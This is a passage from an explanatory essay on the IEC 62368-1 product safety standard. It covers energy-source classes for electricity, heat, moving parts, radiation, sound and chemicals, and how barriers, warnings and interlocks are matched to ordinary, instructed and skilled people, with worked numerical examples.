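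Above 4,000 watts, the manufacturer has to control the spread of fire. Below that, it can choose to prevent ignition instead, and the choice is largely practical. Preventing ignition lets the manufacturer use ordinary plastics in more places, but samples have to be tested by making components fail one at a time, and a change to the circuit may mean testing again. Controlling the spread means paying for more flame-resistant plastics and perhaps an enclosure, but the manufacturer can often prove compliance from data sheets and measurements.

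The strategies also differ in how much they depend on predicting failures. A fault test covers only the faults the tester thinks to introduce, whereas an enclosure protects the surroundings no matter which component inside catches fire. Containment therefore comes closer to the ideal of hazard-based engineering, in which a designer does not need to know how a product will fail.

The drawback is that a fire enclosure protects less completely than a second layer of insulation. If basic insulation fails, the second layer still keeps the current away from the person, but if a component ignites inside a fire enclosure, there has already been a fire, and the product may be ruined. The standard also does not cover the harmful effects of gases from burning material, so a product that fills a room with smoke could still comply.

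Containment can also fail. Robinson (2023), in *Electronic equipment product safety introduction*, shows a photograph from an IEC committee document of a capacitor that caught fire after a mains overvoltage and burned a hole in the enclosure. Robinson does not give the enclosure's rating, so we can't tell from the photograph whether a compliant enclosure would have held. It does show why the IEC regulates how far the enclosure must be from an ignition source, as well as what it is made of.

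### Limited power sources

The manufacturer of a product with a power socket cannot know what a customer will plug in. IEC 62368-1 therefore limits the power supplied to connected equipment to PS2, or to what it calls a limited power source, unless that equipment probably meets the standard itself, as a mouse or scanner would. Audio amplifier outputs are exempt.

A limited power source is a supply whose voltage, current and power all stay within limits that the IEC sets in an annex on connections to building wiring. The manufacturer can keep the supply within these limits through its construction, a resistor or other impedance, a regulator, or an approved current-limiting chip. The manufacturer can also use a fuse, for which separate limits apply.

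| Output voltage with no load (*U*) | Maximum current without a fuse | Maximum fuse rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 20 V | 8 A | 5 A |
| Above 20 V, up to 30 V | 8 A | 100/*U* A |
| Above 30 V, up to 60 V, direct current only | 150/*U* A | 100/*U* A |

Without a fuse, the output must also stay within 100 volt-amperes (100 watts for direct current). A 12-volt supply can deliver the full 8 amperes (96 watts), but a 24-volt supply can deliver only about 4.2 amperes and a 48-volt supply about 2.1. If a regulator limits the output, the output must stay within the limits even after a fault in the regulator.

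If the supply relies on a fuse, the tester bypasses it and checks that the supply delivers no more than 250 volt-amperes and 1,000/*U* amperes. This measures how much energy could overheat the wiring before the fuse blows. The fuse must not be adjustable or reset itself.

Designers want a supply to qualify as a limited power source because this simplifies the equipment it feeds. For the spread of fire, IEC 62368-1 classifies a circuit fed by a limited power source as PS2, so the equipment needs no fire enclosure for that circuit. Robinson lists a limited power source first among his supplementary safeguards for PS2.

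The PS2 and limited power source categories only partly overlap. An unfused 5-volt supply that can deliver 15 amperes is PS2 because it supplies 75 watts, but it exceeds the 8-ampere limit for a limited power source. A 20-volt supply with a 5-ampere fuse can qualify as a limited power source, although the ordinary test at 125 per cent of the fuse rating would measure 125 watts and make it PS3. Ecma International had avoided such mismatches by defining PS2 as any source above PS1 that stayed within the limits for a limited power source.

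### A 5-volt supply, at 2 amperes and at 8

A 5-volt direct-current supply is ES1 because its voltage is far below 60 volts. If an electronic limiter caps the current at 2 amperes, the supply can deliver at most 5 × 2 = 10 watts to a variable resistor, which is within PS1.

The tester still has to test the supply with a fault in it. The normal load, which draws 2 amperes at 5 volts, has a resistance of 2.5 ohms. If a failed regulator lets the output rise to 7 volts, that load receives 7² / 2.5 = 19.6 watts, and the circuit is PS2. To keep it in PS1, the designer has to ensure that no single fault raises the output above about 6.1 volts. Nothing the supply feeds then needs a supplementary safeguard against fire.

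Now suppose the same supply can deliver 8 amperes. It is still ES1, and touching the output is no more dangerous than before. But it can deliver 40 watts, so it is PS2.

A 5-volt supply cannot create an arcing ignition source, and it can create a resistive one only if a component fails with a resistance in a certain range. A component that fails at 2 ohms takes 12.5 watts, which is below the 15-watt criterion. At 1 ohm it takes 25 watts, and at about 0.6 ohms it takes the full 40 watts. In a near-perfect short circuit of 0.1 ohms, the limiter holds the current at 8 amperes and the component takes only 6.4 watts. The dangerous failures lie between about 0.23 and 1.67 ohms, so a tester who tried only dead shorts and open circuits would miss them.

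The designer can test such faults and show that nothing keeps burning, or can use a V-1 circuit board and suitable components and let the faulty part burn. Neither choice requires a fire enclosure for this circuit. At 8 amperes and 40 watts, the supply also qualifies as a limited power source, provided that a fault in the limiter does not raise the current. At 9 amperes it would still be PS2, but without a suitable fuse it would no longer be a limited power source.

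## Heat, moving parts, radiation and chemicals

Electrical hazards can be measured in volts, amperes and watts, but other dangers in a product are harder to quantify. A sharp corner holds no energy, people can't feel X-rays, and a poison may take years to act. If the three classes depend on a single measurable quantity, they should work well for heat, less well for moving parts and radiation, and worst for chemicals. Dangerous AI capabilities have no obvious unit either, so the hazards that are hard to quantify matter more here than the easy ones.

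The IEC bases its class limits on the body's response only for electricity and heat. For other energy sources, it relies on "experience and basic safety standards". The table shows the resulting limits in the 2018 text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted.

| Source | What the tester measures | What decides the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hot surface | Temperature | Limits for each material and contact time |
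| Fan blade | Speed, mass and radius | A formula |
| Other moving part, sharp edge | No set quantity | A judgement about whether it would hurt or injure |
| Equipment that could fall | Mass, and height if mounted | Fixed limits |
| Laser or lamp | Light output | Other IEC standards |
| X-ray source | Dose rate | Fixed limits |
| Personal music player | Sound level or accumulated dose | Fixed limits |
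| Hazardous substance | Whether the container leaks | No numbered classes |

The numbers in this section may differ in the 2023 edition. UL Solutions' *Certification Impact Analysis* (2023), which compares the two editions, has entries on touch temperatures, the RS2 class and sound.

### Touch temperatures

Whether a hot surface burns someone depends on its temperature, its material and the length of contact. Metal passes heat into the skin quickly, while plastic and wood pass it slowly. IEC therefore sets a separate TS1 limit for each combination, in degrees Celsius:

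| Length of contact | Metal | Glass and porcelain | Plastic and rubber | Wood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 second | 70 | 85 | 94 | 140 |
| 1 to 10 seconds | 60 | 71 | 77 | 107 |
| 10 seconds to 1 minute | 51 | 56 | 60 | 60 |
| Over 1 minute | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

The first row covers surfaces that nobody needs to touch to operate the equipment, and the last covers things people hold, such as a phone or the palm rest of a laptop. The TS2 limits are 10 degrees higher throughout, and anything above them is TS3. The limits for a brief touch vary greatly by material, but they are the same for all materials after a minute, because by then even a poor conductor has had time to heat the skin.

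A surface at 65 °C shows how much the class depends on the contact:

| Length of contact | Metal at 65 °C | Plastic at 65 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 second | TS1 | TS1 |
| 1 to 10 seconds | TS2 | TS1 |
| 10 seconds to 1 minute | TS3 | TS2 |
| Over 1 minute | TS3 | TS3 |

A designer can thus lower the class of a 65 °C metal knob without cooling it. If the knob has a plastic or rubber covering at least 0.3 millimetres thick, IEC 62368-1 allows the limits for plastic, which moves the knob from TS2 to TS1 if people touch it for only a few seconds.

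Devices worn against the skin have lower limits, which fall from 48 °C for one minute of contact to 43 °C for eight hours. For contact times in between, such as two hours for a headset whose battery lasts that long, IEC asks the manufacturer to calculate a limit and round it down, but the note with this rule contains no formula. Linear interpolation gives 46 °C for two hours, while interpolation on a logarithmic time scale gives 44 °C.

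UL (2014), in a brief on touch temperatures, traces the limits to ISO 13732-1, a standard on how people respond to contact with hot surfaces. Heat therefore fits the theory about as well as electricity does. The boundary between TS2 and TS3 looks less well founded. The gap is 10 degrees both for metal that someone brushes against and for wood that someone holds for a minute. Burn measurements would be unlikely to produce the same gap every time, so 10 seems more like a convenient round number.

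When the contact time is in doubt, the manufacturer decides it, consistent with the intended use and the instructions. If a phone has a small hot spot that the user can easily avoid by shifting grip, the manufacturer may apply the limits for contact lasting 1 to 10 seconds. A metal spot at 60 °C is then TS1, whereas under the ordinary limits for a handheld device it would be TS3.

The tester measures surface temperatures in a room at about 25 °C and does not adjust the results for hotter rooms. In a 35 °C room, the same surface would be roughly 10 degrees hotter, which is as wide as the entire TS2 temperature range. IEC explains this choice in its companion report.

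The touch temperature rules are more lenient about faults than the general definition of class 1. A TS1 surface may reach the TS2 limits when somebody blocks a vent, as well as after a single fault. If the equipment has obviously broken down, no touch limit applies, presumably because people are then warier of touching it.

A wireless charger can also heat a metal object that the user leaves on it. IEC has the tester place a steel disc, an aluminium ring and a piece of aluminium foil on the charger in turn. The tester runs the charger at full power without a receiver, then with a receiver directly on the object, and then with the receiver 2 mm and 5 mm away from the object. None of the objects may exceed 70 °C, the TS1 limit for a momentary touch of metal.

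The 2018 edition did not cover burns from radiated or convected heat. According to UL Solutions, IEC removed that exclusion in 2023 because such heat can show up in surface temperatures, which the standard already limits. UL Solutions does not expect the change to affect certification.

### Moving parts and sharp edges

For sharp edges and most moving parts, the table of mechanical classes contains no numbers and only repeats the general wording about pain and injury. IEC adds a practical test of injury: whether someone might need a doctor or a hospital emergency department. The tester has to predict that from experience or basic safety standards.

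IEC explains that it does not simply set a limit on kinetic energy because the harm also depends on the shape and elasticity of the part, its speed, and the masses of the equipment and the body part it strikes. Two slowly turning gears, for example, have little kinetic energy but can crush a finger because the motor keeps driving them. The classification can therefore rest only on "typical experience and engineering judgement". Energy still causes the injury in such cases, but the amount does not predict how severe the injury will be.

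Fans are an exception, and IEC gives a formula for them. It uses the speed *N* in revolutions per minute and a factor *K*, which increases with the kinetic energy of the rotating part:

K = 6 × 10⁻⁷ × m × r² × N²

Here *m* is the mass of the moving assembly in kilograms and *r* is the distance from the centre to the blade tip in millimetres. A fan is MS1 if N/15,000 + K/2,400 is no more than 1. A plastic fan above that limit is MS2 if N/44,000 + K/7,200 is no more than 1. For blades of other materials, the MS2 divisors are 22,000 and 3,600. As in the rule for mixed direct and alternating voltage, the higher one quantity is, the lower the other must be to stay within the limit.

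For example, a fan with a moving mass of 30 grams and a radius of 38 millimetres is MS1 at 3,000 revolutions per minute, because *K* is about 234 and the MS1 sum is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. At 10,000 revolutions per minute, *K* rises to about 2,600 and the sum to 1.75, so the fan is no longer MS1. Its MS2 sum is 0.59 with plastic blades, which makes it MS2, and 1.18 with metal blades of the same mass, which makes it MS3.

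UL (2014), in a separate brief on fans, reports that the work of IEC's hazard-based team also led to equivalent requirements in an amendment to the older standard IEC 60950-1. Although the formula gives an exact answer, it simplifies the injury. It distinguishes plastic from other materials but ignores how sharp or flexible a particular blade is.

IEC puts the cutting mechanism of a document shredder in MS3 without an assessment. The tester pushes a wedge-shaped probe at the opening from every direction, with a force of up to 45 newtons for a machine that cuts paper into strips and up to 90 newtons for one that cuts it into small pieces. The probe must not touch a moving part. IEC says the aim is to protect people "including children", the kind of product-specific concern that shaped the older standards.

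### Equipment that could fall or burst

A heavy object can injure someone by toppling over. IEC 62368-1 classes equipment by its mass, including any paper or other supplies inside it. Equipment of up to 7 kilograms is MS1, up to 25 kilograms is MS2, and anything heavier is MS3. The limits are different for equipment mounted on a wall or ceiling. If it is mounted no higher than 2 metres, it is MS1 up to 1 kilogram and MS2 if heavier. Anything mounted higher is MS3.

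Mass and height are easy to check, but neither alone determines the energy an object gains in a fall, which is its mass times its height times the acceleration of gravity. A half-kilogram camera at 2.1 metres would hit the floor with about 10 joules and is MS3. A 40-kilogram television at 1.9 metres would hit it with about 745 joules and is MS2. IEC probably chose the 2-metre boundary because an object above head height can land on somebody's head. That concern is reasonable, but the boundary puts the camera in a higher class than the television despite its much lower energy.

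The same television is in a different class, MS3, if it stands on a cabinet, because it weighs more than 25 kilograms. A 20-kilogram television would be MS2, a class that by definition should not injure anybody. Yet IEC requires both MS2 and MS3 televisions to come with a warning that the set may fall and cause "serious personal injury or death". The warning also includes an instruction never to put toys or remote controls on top, because children might climb to reach them. Class 2 therefore cannot mean the same thing for a falling television as it does for a hot surface. Manufacturers use the television's class to determine which stability tests to do.

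MS1 equipment and equipment fixed in place need none of these tests. Most MS2 and MS3 equipment that does not stand on the floor must stay upright when the tester tilts it by 10 degrees. An MS3 floor-standing cabinet with a surface someone could step on must also withstand a downward force of 800 newtons, about the weight of an 80-kilogram person. Home equipment with a moving picture or front controls needs further tests because it might attract a child. The tester checks whether this equipment slides on tilted glass, unless it stands on the floor. If the equipment is MS3, the tester also pushes it sideways or tilts it by 15 degrees.

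Parts that could burst have no MS1 or MS2 limits. IEC gives two examples of MS3 parts: cathode-ray tubes (the glass picture tubes of older televisions) larger than 160 millimetres across the face, and lamps with an internal pressure above 0.2 megapascals when cold or 0.4 when operating. The lamp's class depends on this simple pressure limit, while more detailed limits apply to its housing. To check the housing, the tester bursts the lamp and catches the glass on a dark, sticky mat. No fragment of 0.8 millimetres or more may escape, and smaller ones may travel no further than 1 metre from the opening. For professional equipment out of the public's reach, the size limit is 5 millimetres.

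### Light and X-rays

The radiation classes cover light, X-rays and sound. For light, IEC mostly refers the designer to other standards. IEC 60825-1 sorts lasers into eight classes, from Class 1 to Class 4 with variants such as 1M and 3R. IEC warns that the laser classes are not classes of the radiation source itself, and its table gives no conversion from them to RS1, RS2 and RS3. However, laser equipment for ordinary or instructed people may not be Class 3B or Class 4.

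The IEC 62471 series uses a different scale for lamps and light-emitting diodes, placing them in an exempt group or one of three risk groups. Ultraviolet light can damage the eyes and skin, blue light the retina, and infrared the cornea and lens. The series assesses each kind of harm separately, so a lamp can belong to a high group for one and a low group for another.

Ultraviolet light that the equipment does not need to emit must stay in the exempt group, while blue light may reach Risk Group 1. Equipment that needs to emit more to work must carry a warning. Lamps for ordinary or instructed people must never reach Risk Group 3. If a lamp exceeds the limits for several kinds of light, its label shows the highest risk group and the warnings for the other kinds. Users could not work out from the risk group alone whether to shield their skin or look away.

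Many small sources need no classification, including indicator lights and the infrared devices in home entertainment equipment. The IEC assumes their output is too low to matter.

X-rays, which cathode-ray tubes can emit, do have RS limits. A source is RS1 if it gives a radiation dose of up to 5 microsieverts an hour at a distance of 50 millimetres, and RS2 if it gives up to 25 microsieverts an hour at 100 millimetres. IEC notes that the lower value is consistent with the International Commission on Radiological Protection's recommendations. The tester takes the RS2 measurement with the covers off, as they would be during maintenance.

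The general meaning of class 2, "painful, but not an injury", makes little sense for radiation that people cannot feel. In practice, IEC treats RS1 as the only acceptable level outside the equipment, whether the equipment is working normally or has a fault. It requires an equipment safeguard between every person and any X-ray source above that level, so RS2 and RS3 lead to essentially the same protection, and the designer needs only the boundary between RS1 and RS2.

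As with touch temperature, the assessment ends if the product obviously breaks down. The tester looks for faults that could raise the tube's voltage, but measures their effect only if the picture stays intelligible for five minutes. IEC appears to assume that nobody will sit in front of a television without a usable picture. It defines an intelligible picture by its size, brightness and resolution.

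### Sound levels and accumulated dose

Loud music damages hearing gradually, so a single reading of its level doesn't fully measure the risk. IEC 62368-1 sets rules for personal music players, including phones that play music. CENELEC notes in the European version of the 2014 edition that these rules cover the sound requirements of an EU mandate, M/452. The 2018 edition lets manufacturers choose between two methods.

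The first is based on the level alone. The tester turns the volume to maximum, plays a fixed test noise that imitates typical programme material, and averages the output over 30 seconds, weighted for the sensitivity of the ear. Up to 85 decibels is RS1, and up to 100 decibels is RS2. An ordinary user may listen to an RS2 source only after acknowledging a warning, and the player must return to RS1 when someone switches it off. It need not repeat the warning more than once every 20 hours of listening.

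If the manufacturer does not know which headphones a customer will use, the tester measures the voltage at the socket. The limits are 27 millivolts for RS1 and 150 millivolts for RS2. These limits work only if headphones are not too sensitive, so IEC requires headphones with an analogue cable to need at least 75 millivolts to produce 94 decibels. The player's class therefore depends partly on a rule for another manufacturer's product.

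The second method adds up exposure over time. The IEC defines a full dose as 80 decibels for 40 hours. If the dose is proportional to sound energy, as is usually assumed, every extra 10 decibels cuts the permitted time to a tenth, so a listener would reach the full dose in 4 hours at 90 decibels and in 24 minutes at 100.

The player must display or sound a warning when the user reaches the full dose, and again after each further full dose. If the user doesn't acknowledge the warning, the volume must fall to RS1. The player must also either limit the 30-second average to 100 decibels or warn the user when the sound reaches that level.

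The two methods can class the same listening differently. An 85-decibel output is RS1 by the first method however long someone listens, but the listener would reach a full dose in under 13 hours. IEC wants to keep only the dose method in future. That method better matches how hearing loss develops, but it makes the class depend on how long the user listens as well as on the player's output. A player can count as RS1 on Monday and RS2 on Friday at the same volume setting, because its user has been listening all week. The dose still leaves out concerts, traffic and noise at work, and IEC asks the manufacturer to tell users about such sources.

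Some of the exemptions are not based on how much sound energy reaches the ear or how the body responds to it. Cassette players are exempt because IEC expected them to disappear within a few years. The sound rules also apply only when a device plays music or video, and testers do not have to test personal music players for faults.

### Chemicals without classes

IEC 62368-1 has no numbered classes for hazardous substances. It requires the manufacturer to reduce people's exposure by containing the substance. The container must be strong enough, and its contents must not damage or degrade it during the product's lifetime. The tester examines how the substance affects the container's material and runs any relevant strength tests, after which the container must not leak.

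If containment isn't practical, the instructions have to specify protective equipment for the user. A substance that can cause injury also needs a warning on the product. A separate annex covers batteries. For the many other substances a product may contain, IEC refers to separate laws, such as the European rules on restricted substances (RoHS) and chemical registration (REACH).

Ozone, which some equipment produces as it runs, is the only substance for which this part of the standard mentions an exposure limit. A note gives the typical long-term limit as 0.1 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. IEC requires the instructions to tell people to take precautions to keep the concentration safe, but does not require testers to measure a machine's ozone against that limit. This is understandable, because the concentration depends on the room's size and ventilation, which the manufacturer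 does not control.

A common scale for chemicals would be hard to construct. Some burn the skin at once, while others painlessly poison an organ over several years, and a gram can be harmless or fatal depending on the substance. The three-block model still applies, since a chemical is a source, a leak is a means of transfer and a container is a safeguard. IEC uses the model for chemicals but does not grade them.

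### Deciding without a common measure

When IEC lacks a quantity that tracks the harm, it still has to tell the designer how much protection to provide. It may use an easily measured substitute, such as mass, or adopt limits set by specialists, as it does for lasers. It may also leave the decision to an experienced tester or, for chemicals, apply one general rule without grades.

All of these make HBSE less general than Nute implies in claiming that engineers can reduce any technology to forms of energy. A designer who knows that a moving part carries kinetic energy still doesn't know how badly it could hurt someone. A stand-in works for the products it was designed for but may be misleading for others, as the camera and the television show. Judgement works better for unusual products, but two competent testers may disagree about whether an edge is MS2 or MS3, and no instrument can settle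 the disagreement.

A manufacturer can avoid that argument by declaring a mechanical source MS3 and protecting people accordingly. For electrical sources, such a declaration mainly saves measurements. It is more useful for a sharp edge, whose class otherwise depends on a judgement that nobody can check by measurement.

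## Matching safeguards to the class and to the person

IEC 62368-1 sets out which safeguards a designer must put between an energy source and the people who might reach it, depending on the source's class and the kind of person. For example, a repair technician may work next to bare mains terminals, but a child near the same terminals needs two barriers.

### Kinds of safeguard

IEC groups safeguards partly by the conditions under which they have to work:

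- A basic safeguard protects people in normal use and under abnormal conditions such as a blocked vent.
- A supplementary safeguard comes on top of the basic one and protects people if the basic one fails.
- A double safeguard is a basic and a supplementary safeguard together.
- A reinforced safeguard is a single safeguard that works in normal use, under abnormal conditions and after a single fault.

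IEC 62368-1 also groups safeguards by where they are. An equipment safeguard is a physical part of the product, such as its insulation. An installation safeguard is part of the building, and a personal safeguard is protective gear that someone wears. A behavioural safeguard is something a person does to avoid the energy. Ordinary people mostly rely on an instructional safeguard, which is roughly a warning with instructions. Instructed people take precautions they learned from a skilled person, and skilled people use their own training.

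IEC gives examples of how most of these can serve in each role:

| Location | Basic | Supplementary | Reinforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | Basic insulation | A second layer of insulation | Reinforced insulation |
| Installation | Wire of adequate size | Circuit breaker or fuse | Socket outlet |
| Personal | Gloves | Insulating floor mat | Insulated glove for handling live conductors |
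| Instructional | Instruction to unplug a telecommunication cable before opening the cover | Warning about hot parts behind a door | Warning about hot parts in an office photocopier |

Against fire, IEC lists only basic and supplementary equipment safeguards, not reinforced ones.

The manufacturer fully controls only the equipment safeguards. IEC sets no requirements for installation or personal safeguards in this standard, but assumes they are available and work. Earthing, for example, depends on both the product and the building. An earthed metal case has no working supplementary safeguard until someone plugs the product into an earthed socket. If the socket's earth connection is broken, the product still works as usual, and the user has no way of noticing the fault.

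### What each person needs

An ordinary person is anyone without the relevant training, including users, bystanders and visitors. An instructed person has learned from a skilled person to recognise energy sources that can cause pain and avoid touching them by accident, or works under a skilled person's supervision. A skilled person has enough education or experience to identify the hazards and protect themselves and others. The standard contains no test of skill. In Germany a person may have to meet legal requirements to count as instructed or skilled, and in Australia some of the work may need a licence.

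These are IEC's general rules, which other clauses can override for particular hazards:

| Source | Ordinary person | Instructed person | Skilled person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class 1 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Class 2 | At least a basic safeguard | The person's own precautions | The person's own skill |
| Class 3 | A double safeguard in the equipment, or a reinforced safeguard | A double safeguard in the equipment, or a reinforced safeguard | The person's own skill, with a guard in some servicing work |

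Most of the table follows from how much harm IEC accepts for each type of person. IEC accepts that a single fault may cause an ordinary person pain, but not injury, so one barrier is enough for a class 2 source. A class 3 source can injure the person if its only barrier fails, so IEC requires a second one.

An instructed person may be exposed to pain at any time but should never be exposed to injury, even after a fault. Class 2 parts can therefore be bare. Class 3 parts need as much protection as they do for an ordinary person, because IEC does not let training replace either barrier against injury.

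Equipment made only for restricted areas, such as a server room, needs just the safeguards for instructed and skilled people, because restricted access replaces some barriers in the product. The instructions must state that the equipment is only for such areas. A manufacturer may always provide more protection than the table requires, for example by protecting technicians with the barriers meant for the public.

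### What IEC changed from the Ecma rules

In 2002 Ecma International expressed its rules for electric shock as numbers of safeguards:

| Person | ES1 | ES2 | ES3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Instructed | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Skilled | 0 | 0 | 1 |

IEC kept this pattern for ordinary and instructed people and extended it from electric shock to other forms of energy. It also began to count precautions and skill as safeguards. An instructed person beside an ES2 part, who had no safeguard under Ecma's rules, has a "precautionary safeguard" under IEC's, although the equipment is the same.

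The main change concerns skilled people. Ecma wanted bare ES3 parts placed or guarded so that a technician was unlikely to touch them by accident while servicing something else. IEC's general rule lets a skilled person access an unguarded class 3 source. It requires a guard only when the technician is servicing one class 3 source and another is nearby.

IEC explains the exception in the companion report to the 2014 edition. A technician concentrating on one dangerous part may be startled and jerk an arm into another, or brush against it in a cramped space. Knowing about the second part does not prevent an involuntary movement. The same reasoning seems to apply to a technician replacing a harmless part next to a live one. Ecma's rule covered that case, but IEC's general rule, read literally, does not.

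Ecma also required no safeguard for ES2 parts if an ordinary person could touch no more than 10 square millimetres of them. IEC's general rules have no such exemption. Between circuits, Ecma required one safeguard separating ES1 from ES2, and two separating ES3 from either of them. These safeguards are needed because a fault between circuits could make a touchable part dangerous even if nobody opened the product.

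### Why two barriers, and when one is enough

Two barriers help only if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each barrier fails in one product in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in one product in a million. But if a single event, such as overheating, destroys both in one product in ten thousand, that event accounts for about 99 per cent of double failures. The second barrier then adds much less protection than it would if the failures were independent.

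IEC 62368-1 sets no failure rates and mostly assumes that safeguards are independent. For internal wiring, for example, it assumes that two independent fixings will not come loose at the same time. A wire soldered and also held near the joint by something else therefore counts as secure. A wire held only by solder may not, because it could spring free and touch a part that should be isolated from it.

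The rule also works better if someone notices the first failure. When basic insulation fails inside an earthed metal case, current flows to earth and will usually blow a fuse or trip a breaker. When one of two insulating layers fails, the product may keep running for years with only the other layer left. IEC 62368-1 requires the remaining safeguard to protect people after the first fails, but its general rule does not require the product to reveal the failure.

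A reinforced safeguard has no second barrier behind it, so it has to be stronger from the start. Ecma called it a "single, robust safeguard", deemed equivalent to two. IEC turns this into measurable requirements for each type of construction. On a printed circuit board with an insulating coating, the designer has to leave these distances between conductors:

| Peak working voltage | Basic or supplementary insulation | Reinforced insulation |
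| --- | --- | --- |
| 354 V | 0.56 mm | 1.12 mm |
| 895 V | 1.8 mm | 3.6 mm |
| 1,770 V | 3.4 mm | 4.2 mm |
| 2,830 V | 5.0 mm | 5.0 mm |

Up to 895 volts, reinforced insulation needs exactly twice the distance that basic insulation does, which makes sense because it replaces two barriers. Above that the difference shrinks, and from 2,830 volts up the distances are the same. The testing still differs, because for double or reinforced insulation on coated boards, the manufacturer has to apply a high voltage to every board it makes.

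Inside a multilayer circuit board, basic insulation can be any thickness. Reinforced insulation must be a single layer at least 0.4 millimetres thick or one of several approved alternatives. A manufacturer that uses two thin sheets must test every finished board, but does not have to if it uses three or more, presumably because two would remain if one were flawed.

For insulated transformer wire, the minimum test voltage for reinforced insulation is twice that for basic insulation. The finest round wires, for example, must withstand at least 3,000 volts for reinforced insulation, compared with 1,500 for basic insulation.

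Designers may use double and reinforced safeguards interchangeably. Their equivalence depends on IEC's judgement, because testers simulate the failure of each half of a double safeguard but never the failure of a reinforced one. Confidence in a reinforced safeguard therefore depends on its dimensions and the tests it passes beforehand.

### Limit the energy first, warn last

IEC bases its order of preference on ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards. The companion report matches the two as follows:

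| Guide 51 | IEC 62368-1 |
| --- | --- |
| Inherently safe design | 1. Limit all energy hazards to class 1 |
| Guards and protective devices | 2. Equipment safeguards; 3. Installation safeguards |
| Information for users | 4. Behavioural safeguards; 5. Instructional safeguards |

The steps come in this order because a product that contains only harmless energy is likely to stay harmless, whereas guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may ignore instructions. A designer who runs a lamp from 48 volts DC instead of 150 keeps the circuit within ES1, so nobody needs protection from shock even if the lamp's case comes off.

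The companion report lists instructional safeguards after behavioural ones, although the standard treats an instruction as one form of behavioural safeguard. The report also leaves out personal safeguards. Its ranking is therefore a general guide to design rather than a precise classification.

IEC's introduction to the standard puts equipment safeguards first because many products cannot work without dangerous energy, and these safeguards work without people having to know or do anything. Installation safeguards are for protection that is only possible on site, such as bolting a cabinet to the floor. Behavioural safeguards are for equipment that needs an accessible energy source.

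The introduction is not binding, but the requirements encourage the same approach. A class 1 source needs no safeguard, so lowering a source's energy to class 1 can save the cost of a barrier. For an ordinary person near a class 3 source, the general rule is a double safeguard in the equipment. A manufacturer can rely on an installation, personal or behavioural safeguard only where a specific clause allows it. Without that restriction, a manufacturer could comply by printing a warning on a dangerous product.

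### When a warning can replace a barrier

Some equipment would be useless behind a complete barrier. The cutter in a commercial printer has to reach the paper, and a technician may have to work on a machine while it is live. IEC accepts an instructional safeguard in place of an equipment safeguard in three situations:

- a barrier would interfere with the equipment's function or prevent it;
- exposure to the energy is essential for the equipment to work correctly;
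- someone needs access to a place where the equipment must stay live during servicing.

When exposure is essential, the designer should also consider whether the instruction should tell people to wear protective gear. IEC treats a warning as equivalent to a reinforced safeguard only in exceptional cases, when providing all the appropriate safeguards would prevent the equipment from working as intended.

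A complete warning normally has a symbol or words that identify the hazard, a description of what could happen, and an instruction for avoiding it. IEC's example for a hot part begins "Hot parts!", followed by a warning about burned fingers and an instruction to wait half an hour after switching off. Any part of the warning on the product itself must be visible before the person reaches the energy source, and as close to it as reasonably possible. The longer explanation can go in the manual.

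An ordinary person does not become an instructed person by reading a warning. Otherwise, a manufacturer could leave every class 2 part exposed and put a label beside it.

When an ordinary person has to remove a basic safeguard to service a product, IEC's general rule allows exposure to class 2 sources only. An instruction that the person can see before removing the safeguard must show where the source is, how to stay safe and how to put the safeguard back. For equipment used at home, the manufacturer must also warn adults not to let children remove the safeguard.

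Under IEC 62368-1, testers strike, squeeze and drop physical barriers, but they check warnings mainly by inspection, which can confirm that a label's content and placement are correct. The standard's general rules do not require testing whether users notice, understand or follow the warning. That is a good reason to rank warnings last among safeguards, and it makes them weakest for the people who most need protection, such as young children who cannot read.

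### Deciding what a person can reach

A barrier doesn't protect people if they can get a finger around it, so the tester has to establish what people can touch. IEC specifies a set of probes to stand in for the human body, including jointed steel fingers. A part is accessible if the specified probe can touch it.

The tester first moves the jointed finger over every surface and opening, in any position and without appreciable force, then pushes a straight version against the openings that kept the jointed finger out, with a force of 30 newtons, about the weight of 3 kilograms. If the straight finger gets in, the tester pushes the jointed one through with up to the same force and feels for parts behind the opening. If an opening is wide enough for an arm but not a shoulder, the search extends to 762 millimetres.

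One test finger is for equipment that children are likely to reach, such as products for homes and schools, and another is for everything else. If the manufacturer uses the second, the instructions must state that the product is unsuitable for places where children are likely to be present. Ecma had used a more complicated scheme with two child-sized fingers, one for children under three and one for those up to 14, and pushed them with 10 newtons, which is less force than IEC uses.

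Parts behind a door count as accessible if a person can open it without a tool. Parts behind a panel held by screws generally do not, unless the instructions tell someone to reach behind it. If the instructions require a person to touch a part, it counts as accessible regardless of the probe test results, even if reaching it takes a tool. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on screws to protect users from a dangerous part that the instructions tell them to adjust.

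### Testing whether the barrier survives

A case that keeps fingers out on the test bench might crack the first time somebody drops it. The tester therefore checks solid safeguards that ordinary or instructed people can reach, with tests that depend on how people will handle the product:

| Equipment | Steady push | Drop or impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-held, portable or plugged directly into a socket | 100 N | Three drops from 1 m |
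| Movable equipment that ordinary people lift as part of its use | 250 N | Three drops from 0.75 m |
| Most other equipment | 250 N | A 500-gram steel ball falling 1.3 m |

The tester applies the push for about five seconds through a disc 30 millimetres across. A force of 250 newtons is roughly the weight of 25 kilograms. The steel ball strikes with about 6.4 joules. If the enclosure serves only to contain fire, the ball falls 0.41 metres and strikes with about 2 joules. The blow may be weaker because a crack in such an enclosure matters only if a fire also starts.

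Moulded plastic can also warp as stresses from its manufacture relax. To check for this, the tester may put the product in an oven for seven hours, at 70 °C or at 10 °C above its highest temperature measured in an earlier heating test, whichever is higher.

After these tests, the safeguards must still work, and no class 3 source may have become accessible to an ordinary or instructed person. Power sources are exempt from the access rule because PS3 describes the danger of fire rather than of touch. The product itself does not have to work, so a radio that stops playing after a drop can pass, but it fails if the case has cracked and exposed live parts, even if it still plays.

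### Safety interlocks

People have to open some products regularly, for instance to clear a paper jam. A safety interlock lowers the class of the energy source before a person can reach it. For an ordinary person, it has to bring a class 2 or class 3 source down to class 1. For an instructed person, it has to bring a class 3 source down to class 2 or lower.

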